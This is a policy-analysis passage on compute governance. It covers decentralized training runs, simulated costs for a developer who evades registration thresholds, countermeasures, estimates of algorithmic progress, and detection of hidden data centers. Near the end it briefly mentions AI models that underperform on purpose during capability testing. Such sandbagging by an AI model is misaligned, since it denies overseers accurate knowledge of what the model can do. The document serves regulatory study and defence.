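*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates the delay with round numbers. If a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, the chips spend 20% of their time waiting. Over the public internet, the exchange might take a minute, and the chips would do useful work only about 6% of the time.

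Links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). Internet connections carry about a thousand times less, with delays thousands of times longer. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) at that speed would take about 5,000 years if the sites synchronized after every batch.

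### Sending less data

One remedy is to synchronize less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in which each site trains its copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before the sites average their results. In Kryś and colleagues' example, this raises the share of time the chips spend on useful work from 6% to 97%.

Training over many sites produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that a run over eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute to match a run at one site. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the compute by 1.5 again, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data center.

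Sites can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers they send, or by sending only the largest changes and keeping the rest for later. Covenant-72B, a run described below, did both and cut the data in each exchange 146-fold. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this kind of compression wastes only about 1% of the compute. A later version of DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so much of the remaining delay no longer holds up training.

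Both of these remedies still require every site to hold the whole model. Sites with little memory can split it instead, so that each holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site. Avraham and colleagues compressed these results about a hundredfold. As models grow, communication increases more slowly than computation, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it sends but quadruples the computation. But each transfer loses some information. Rahman calculates, on cautious assumptions, that splitting a model into eight stages wastes 44% of the compute.

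All of these methods reduce traffic between sites. Chips within a site still exchange data at every step, so the detectors described in the previous section should recognize training at any site where a monitor can install them.

### One operator or many contributors

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of project that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a training run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute computing power over the internet, with no central coordinator.

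Large companies distribute training mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. (Despite the title, this is distributed training in Kryś and colleagues' sense.) The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough power there, because many sites mean more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering.

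Such a run would be difficult to hide, since even the smallest site would draw about 300 megawatts. The monitor would mainly face the accounting problem of the eight logs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears of losing track of decentralized training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier model, even across several locations, and governments can follow their chip purchases. The accounting gets harder if an operator rents from several cloud providers at once. Kryś and colleagues think the providers might detect this from data volumes and network addresses, but only if they share information.

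Organizers of decentralized runs advertise them to attract contributors, so a monitor doesn't have to search for them, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a run or how to stop it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central coordinator might have no off switch. Recent projects still have central components. In Avraham and colleagues' system, a single service admits every new machine, and the contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. An authority that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to approach.

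Treaty designers worry about a training run that one organization secretly controls but spreads over sites as small as those volunteers use. No such run is publicly known, so the evidence comes from open projects and simulation.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main decentralized pretraining runs, along with Orion-100B, a test by one developer on rented chips. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training. Where the developers don't give the compute, the table uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

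| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | About 65% of data center speed |
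| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of data center efficiency |

(The first and third efficiency figures count only time lost to communication. They leave out any loss in the quality of the model.)

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 active at any one time, each using eight or more Nvidia B200 chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). They alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of exchanging results. INTELLECT-1 needed about eight minutes per exchange for a model one-seventh the size.

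The models also improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the runs differ in data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralization. It still suggests that slow links no longer prevent developers from training a competent model of this size, though Covenant-72B came well over two years after Llama 2 70B.

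The two later runs tested how small a contributor can be. Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and kept running as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. No machine held the whole model, so an inspector who seized one would have found only a fragment. Orion-100B split a much larger model among single chips in five data centers. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a test of viability, and the developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At its reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed nearly four years to process as much data as Covenant-72B did.

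### Is the gap closing?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

This arithmetic is roughly right. If one side grows 20-fold a year and the other fivefold, the gap shrinks fourfold a year, so a gap of 1,000 closes in five years and a gap of about 2,000 in five and a half. The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI derives the 20-fold rate from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which is 20-fold a year over four and a half years but only 14-fold over five. At 14-fold, catching up would take more than six and a half years.

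Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long. It thinks engineers can overcome slow connections, but decentralized projects will struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the current growth could continue for three to six years. However, at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so decentralized runs would reach this ceiling well before the catch-up date.

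One of Epoch AI's figures also overstates the speed of decentralized networks. Epoch AI puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times in Lidin and colleagues' report imply that it took nearly three months, at about 7 × 10^16 operations per second. The data center was therefore probably more than 4,000 times faster.

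Developments in 2026 support the doubts. Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch AI made its estimates, and no larger decentralized run appears to have finished since. If the earlier trend had continued, a run of about 10^25 FLOP would be expected by now. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which only matches the growth rate of frontier training compute. Epoch AI's range for the runs before Covenant-72B extends to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice what the token count for Consilience implies. If the higher figure is right, Covenant-72B did not raise the record.

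A few runs can't establish a reliable rate, and one large project could change the estimate. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan, following a governance crisis, to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. Other groups have less reason to set records. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced that the company would train several models in parallel and concentrate on quality, after Consilience had shown that large runs were possible.

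Groups that want a large open model may not need to pool chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on computing power donated by a single foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and was due to finish pretraining on 1 December. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as training Covenant-72B took.

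Decentralized training could pass a fixed compute threshold without ever catching the frontier, though. Covenant-72B used about 20 times less compute than the EU's threshold and about 200 times less than California's. If decentralized training compute grew fivefold a year, a run would pass the EU's threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029, even if the frontier remained thousands of times ahead.

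### What a secret run would cost

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated a well-funded developer that avoids registration by keeping every site small. The size limit comes from a 2025 proposal by other MIRI researchers, the strictest Rahman found. It would require registration of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP. The developer has ordinary internet connections and up to two years to train. The simulation calculates what the developer could train and how much the hardware would cost, but not the chance of getting caught.

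| Target (FLOP) | Equivalent to | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI proposal | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
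| 10^26 | California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.)

The targets already allow for the losses from infrequent and compressed exchanges. The last column, quality-adjusted compute, also corrects for the limit on model size. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. Quality-adjusted compute is the compute that a well-planned run in a single data center would need to produce an equally good model.

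Rahman concludes that distributed training on unregistered hardware can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. The table supports the first claim much better than the second. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the cost about 124-fold but raises quality-adjusted compute only about 3.3-fold, to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets the equivalent of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer training methods would make the model better than GPT-4, but legitimate developers have those methods too.

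Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often deliberately overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. But the run at 10^26 uses 51 times the efficient amount of data for its size. Rahman assumes the evader can find enough data, and says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run at 10^26 would process about 235 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Marin. An evader without that much data would have to reuse some, which would lower the quality further.

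The two-year limit also favors the evader. A run becomes pointless if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish a better model sooner. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, this is true of runs longer than about four and a half months. A two-year run makes sense only if a treaty has already slowed the whole field, which is not the situation under the EU and California laws. To finish in four and a half months, the evader would need more than five times as many chips, which would raise the cost of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to at least $165 million.

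In another respect, the costs are too high, because the laws count every operation in a training run, including those that distribution wastes. The run in the 10^25 row would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so it would pass the EU threshold little more than a third of the way through.

Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B is a partial check on this extrapolation because it trained about 17 copies of a much larger model. Its compression worked so well that Rahman raised the simulator's default from 16-fold to 150-fold. (Its contributors each had at least about 18 H100-equivalents, so they would have had to register under the MIRI proposal.) The estimates for two and 34 sites are therefore fairly close to what engineers have done, but those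 for thousands of sites depend almost entirely on the formulas. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

Rahman and the two researchers who spoke to Transformer disagree less than it seems. Heim and Pilz were discussing frontier models, which still require far more chips than an evader could cheaply spread across many sites. Rahman's strongest results concern fixed thresholds that frontier models now exceed, and many companies could afford $31 million or even $165 million.

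### What many sites give away

Rahman also rated six countermeasures. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried these measures against a hidden distributed run.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
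| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Internet monitoring works poorly because most traffic is encrypted and each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, well below an average American household's download speed. In the simulation, cutting connection speeds from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of training with 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow down everyone's internet to do this, and an evader could still pay for a faster connection.

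The recommended measures exploit the inefficiency and complexity of distributed training. The inefficiency forces an evader to buy more chips, so a registry is more likely to show that some are missing. A registry works much better against large runs. The 34 sites in the 10^25 row hold about 540 H100-equivalents. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so a registry would have to account for all but one in 29,000 to rule out such a run. For a run in the 10^26 row, it would have to account for all but about one in 200. Most chips already in use can't report their location, so the registry would have gaps for years.

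More sites also mean more purchases, more technicians and more people who might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance of exposure during the run, independently of the others. Two sites then have a 2% chance of exposing the run, 34 sites a 29% chance and 625 sites a 99.8% chance. As in the inspection game, splitting a run can therefore backfire, because although smaller sites use less power and give off less heat, every site needs someone to set it up and maintain it.

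The argument is less persuasive at the low end. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, and a few trusted technicians could look after 34 such sites. A state could also use military bases and vetted staff, which helps explain why Rahman rates whistleblower programs low against states.

Existing and proposed registration rules measure a cluster only by its computing speed. A site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed can therefore stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman would add a memory threshold, requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This would cut the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. An evader would need about five times as many sites for the same quality and pay about 50% more to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary research servers would remain exempt.

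If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Rahman assumes for the current environment, that progress would offset the higher cost in less than five months. The cheapest routes to 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP in Rahman's table already stay within the memory limit, so the proposal would not make them more expensive. The proposal would probably help more by increasing the number of sites than by raising costs, because more sites give whistleblowers and inspectors more opportunities to expose the training.

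Inspectors who find one site may discover records there that lead to the others. But some newer training methods allow a run to continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time.

### Does reinforcement learning change the picture?

Pretraining is the hardest phase to spread over many sites. After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This phase is easier to spread out because most of the machines only generate attempts. They send back text instead of bulky weight changes, and they can keep working with weights that are a few updates old.

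Kryś and colleagues say that the model may do a thousand forward passes for every update of its weights. That ratio overstates the difference in arithmetic, because an update also needs a backward pass over the text the model learns from, and a backward pass takes more arithmetic than a forward pass. But as Epoch AI points out, generating text uses chips inefficiently and so occupies them for longer, and many attempts never contribute to an update.

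The largest decentralized example is INTELLECT-2, which started from a published model with 32 billion parameters and used more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. If a run of 10^25 FLOP had the same split, 8 × 10^24 would go to generation and only 2 × 10^24 to the updates.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from inference, as many of the chip detectors must. California's threshold counts reinforcement learning by the developer, but a detector would classify most of that work as inference. To recognize it as part of a training run, a monitor would have to find out where the generated text goes. An evader who starts from a published model can also skip the pretraining that Rahman's simulation covers.

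So far, though, there is little evidence that decentralized reinforcement learning works well. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralization. Its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, and that the effect of reinforcement learning on policy was highly uncertain.

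If the method works at scale, Rahman's countermeasures will be somewhat less effective, because they depend on an evader having to buy chips for new sites and hire people to run them. A company that already serves customers could generate attempts on its declared inference chips, without extra purchases or buildings and with hardly any new witnesses.

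## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A developer willing to wait may not need to hide, because more efficient algorithms can bring a run's compute under a threshold. How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of this decline range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

### Three falling costs

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a score on a test and track how much training compute developers needed to reach it each year. If a new method reaches the score with a third of the operations, efficiency has risen threefold. Despite the name, the measurement also includes gains from better training data. A compute threshold is set in the same operations, so it goes out of date at the rate that efficiency rises.

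Chips have also become cheaper, with the computing speed a dollar buys rising about 1.37-fold a year. More developers can therefore afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's rules still apply because the run uses the same amount of compute. The two gains multiply, so if the compute needed falls threefold a year and its price falls 1.37-fold, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about fourfold a year.

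The price of using a finished model is falling faster than the price of chips. People can easily mistake this for a fall in training compute, because analysts report both as the amount needed to reach a fixed score.

### Estimates from past models

The threefold rate in Rahman's simulation is close to an older estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a formula of this form:

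error = A/(P × p^t)^α + B/(T × q^t)^β

P is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in the training data and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. After each year of progress, a model can reach the same error with p times fewer parameters and q times fewer tokens. Training compute is proportional to P × T, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of p × q every year. In the best fit, it halves every 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

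The formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time. Newer models also had more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and accepted that this problem could make the true rate up to nine times slower. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method.

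Most newer estimates are higher. A common approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. Comparing models further apart in time gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

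Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, including improvements after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher. It concerns reproducing capabilities that someone has already reached, which is what matters to a monitor worried about their spread. Scher fitted a line for each capability level, averaged the lines using weights chosen by judgment, and found that the compute needed halved about every two months. Epoch AI lists Scher's median estimate as 16-fold a year, so the choice of average makes a large difference.

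### Gains that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead of historical records. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency over the LSTM, an older type of network, but all the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

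In their reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the progress from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time, to transformers, which can process a whole passage at once during training. The other was a better division of compute between model size and training data. Both changes save more when a developer has more compute. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

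Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the better division of compute by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together, these reduce it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give chips in ten years.

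If this is right, past rates may overstate the gains an evader can expect. Current models already use both changes, so nobody can gain from them again. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, their advantage over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A limit on compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because developers may discover some improvements only in large runs. A treaty that capped training would then keep its threshold effective for longer.

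But the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale at which the main conclusion applies. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover methods introduced after 2023. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data could help small developers too.

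Progress may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Ho suspects that a shortage of compute would limit automated researchers, but still gives about a 15% chance that they would improve efficiency by a factor of 100,000 in a year. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would then need 10^21, which one server with eight H100s could perform in about four days.

### The price of using a model

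The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a capability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

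These figures describe the cost of running a finished model, including the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition. The price per question can fall even while training compute rises, as when developers overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. If training compute fell threefold a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 in 25 months. Misreading the 13-fold figure as a fall in training compute would shorten that estimate to 11 months.

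*The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper led by Gundlach, finds that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall is about threefold a year when the analysis uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure alongside the 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures do not independently confirm one another, because the one from prices measures the efficiency of running models and the one from 2024 measures the efficiency of training them.

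Even the fall in price depends on what analysts count. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price of AI of a given quality fell only about 2.1-fold a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' greater token use outweighed the lower price per token. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6.

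| Source | What falls | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed score, at 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed score | About threefold | 25 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Training compute, including post-training | Tenfold | 12 months |
| MIRI (Scher) | Training compute to match an existing capability | 60-fold | 7 months |
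| Chip prices | Price of a unit of computing speed | 1.37-fold | 88 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of running a model that reaches a fixed score | 13-fold | 11 months |

Only the first four rows matter for a compute threshold. Threefold is a reasonable working figure, but a regulator should also plan for tenfold, because the older estimates largely leave out gains from post-training.

### More developers, and a frontier that moves away

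Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer gets more capability from the same budget, so those with the most compute can still reach new capabilities first.

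Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP this year and a smaller developer uses 10^25. Training efficiency triples each year for both. The leader also increases its training compute fivefold each year, while the smaller developer's stays the same. After two years, the smaller developer's run can do what would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP with this year's methods, almost matching the leader's first run. But the leader now trains with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and its advantage in compute has grown from tenfold to 250-fold.

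In this example, a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would still cover the leader but not the smaller developer, who now has nearly the capability the threshold was meant to identify. If larger runs benefit more from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the leader's advantage would be greater.

DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 on most standard tests, even though GPT-4 exceeds the EU's compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24, according to figures Rahman collected. People who only want to use a capability may not have to train a model. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

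In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Not all of this spending goes to training, but its growth makes it likely that the largest training runs will stay above today's thresholds.

GPT-5 is one exception. It used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes. Its estimated training compute was above the EU's threshold but below the one California adopted the month after the model's release. A larger model could still make OpenAI subject to the California law. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

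### Borrowed training and longer thinking

A developer can also benefit from compute that someone else has already used, through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could reproduce most of the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT and the model it learned from were tiny by current standards, though, so the ratio may be quite different today.

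When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so some apparent algorithmic progress comes from distillation. A rule could also count the larger model's compute, but this is difficult if another company owns that model, especially if the distillation is covert. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, since someone must train the more capable model first.

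Another way around a training threshold is to use more compute each time the model answers a question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. This requires each of the four tenfold increases in inference to be worth about 5.6 times as much pretraining, which is within the range Ord cites, but the gains often level off after a few such increases.

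This method suits a small number of important tasks. If an answer normally costs one cent, 10,000 times as much inference raises the cost to $100. A company could hardly serve millions of customers at that price, but someone who wanted help with a weapon might need only 100 answers, for $10,000. The price of running models does matter here, because a 13-fold fall in a year would cut the cost of those answers to about $770.

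Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a model with four billion parameters that matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model through a new way to use extra compute at inference. They also discuss gains from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day vulnerability. A developer can add such tools without training the model again.

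Ord thinks thresholds still have some use despite these developments. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. But the threshold is a worse guide to which smaller models are safe to ignore.

### Changing what the rule covers

Regulators could lower the threshold. Ord considers a second threshold, for example at 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large amounts of inference, but warns that it would complicate a clear rule. To keep covering the same capability, regulators would also have to divide the threshold by ten about every two years if efficiency rose threefold a year, and every year if it rose tenfold. A three-month training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,000 H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 300, and a run of 10^23 takes about 30, which may be too few for a monitor to find.

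Each reduction would also bring more harmless projects under the rule. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how a fixed threshold gradually covers startups and other small developers as compute gets cheaper, while a higher one misses small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million. The cost condition would have spared small developers as compute got cheaper, but it would also have made it easier to train a capable model without being covered.

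Testing a model's capabilities avoids having to guess how efficient its training was. As Ord notes, the EU's AI Act lets regulators use capabilities to decide which models to cover, while California's law does not. However, a regulator can test only a model it knows about, and the results come after at least some of the training. The results also depend on how much inference and which tools the tester provides. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Models that underperform on purpose, like those in the experiments described earlier, would make that question harder to answer.

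A third option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. A company with a large AI research budget would have safety duties even if it kept each training run below the threshold. Ord thinks this could help with powerful models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may not know exist. California already does this in part, since its heaviest duties depend on the developer's revenue. Goemans and colleagues would add rules for cloud providers and for companies that build products on models, though they acknowledge practical, legal and technical obstacles.

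Rules for large developers are well suited to new capabilities because those developers usually reach them first. They do little about a small group that reproduces an old capability cheaply, or a secret state program that reports no revenue. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore recommend that governments use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defenses against it, and consider slowing the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

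## Finding hidden data centers

Lowering a compute threshold helps only if the monitor can find the smaller sites that the new threshold covers. The operator of an undeclared data center files no reports and admits no inspectors, so the monitor has to recognize the site from outside, by its appearance, electricity use or associated paperwork. Searching remains useful as long as the monitor can reliably find any site with enough chips for a forbidden run.

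### What gives a site away

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a modern AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment extends around the building or onto the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look for this equipment together with two other features: rows of backup generators, and a substation where the site connects to the grid. A large warehouse may have a similar footprint, but only trucks or loading areas are visible around its edges, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which also studies satellite images of nuclear sites.)

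Paperwork often reveals more than images do. A US data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit may list their number and capacity. Some permit applications also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Electricity records can help too, because an AI data center draws a lot of power around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night.

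AI tools speed up the search through documents. Epoch AI's analysts use them to locate local permit databases and search the files. If satellite images don't show where a site is, searching text sources often finds a more precise address. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trains a classifier on public disclosures to identify data centers that are likely to run AI. Few operators disclose whether their facilities run AI, so the method treats the other facilities as unlabeled instead of assuming that they don't.

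All of these tools depend on filed or published documents, so they are much less useful against an evader who describes a site as a cold store in every application. Searching the images themselves avoids this weakness, but FAS calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" because it would need a large amount of training imagery and data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

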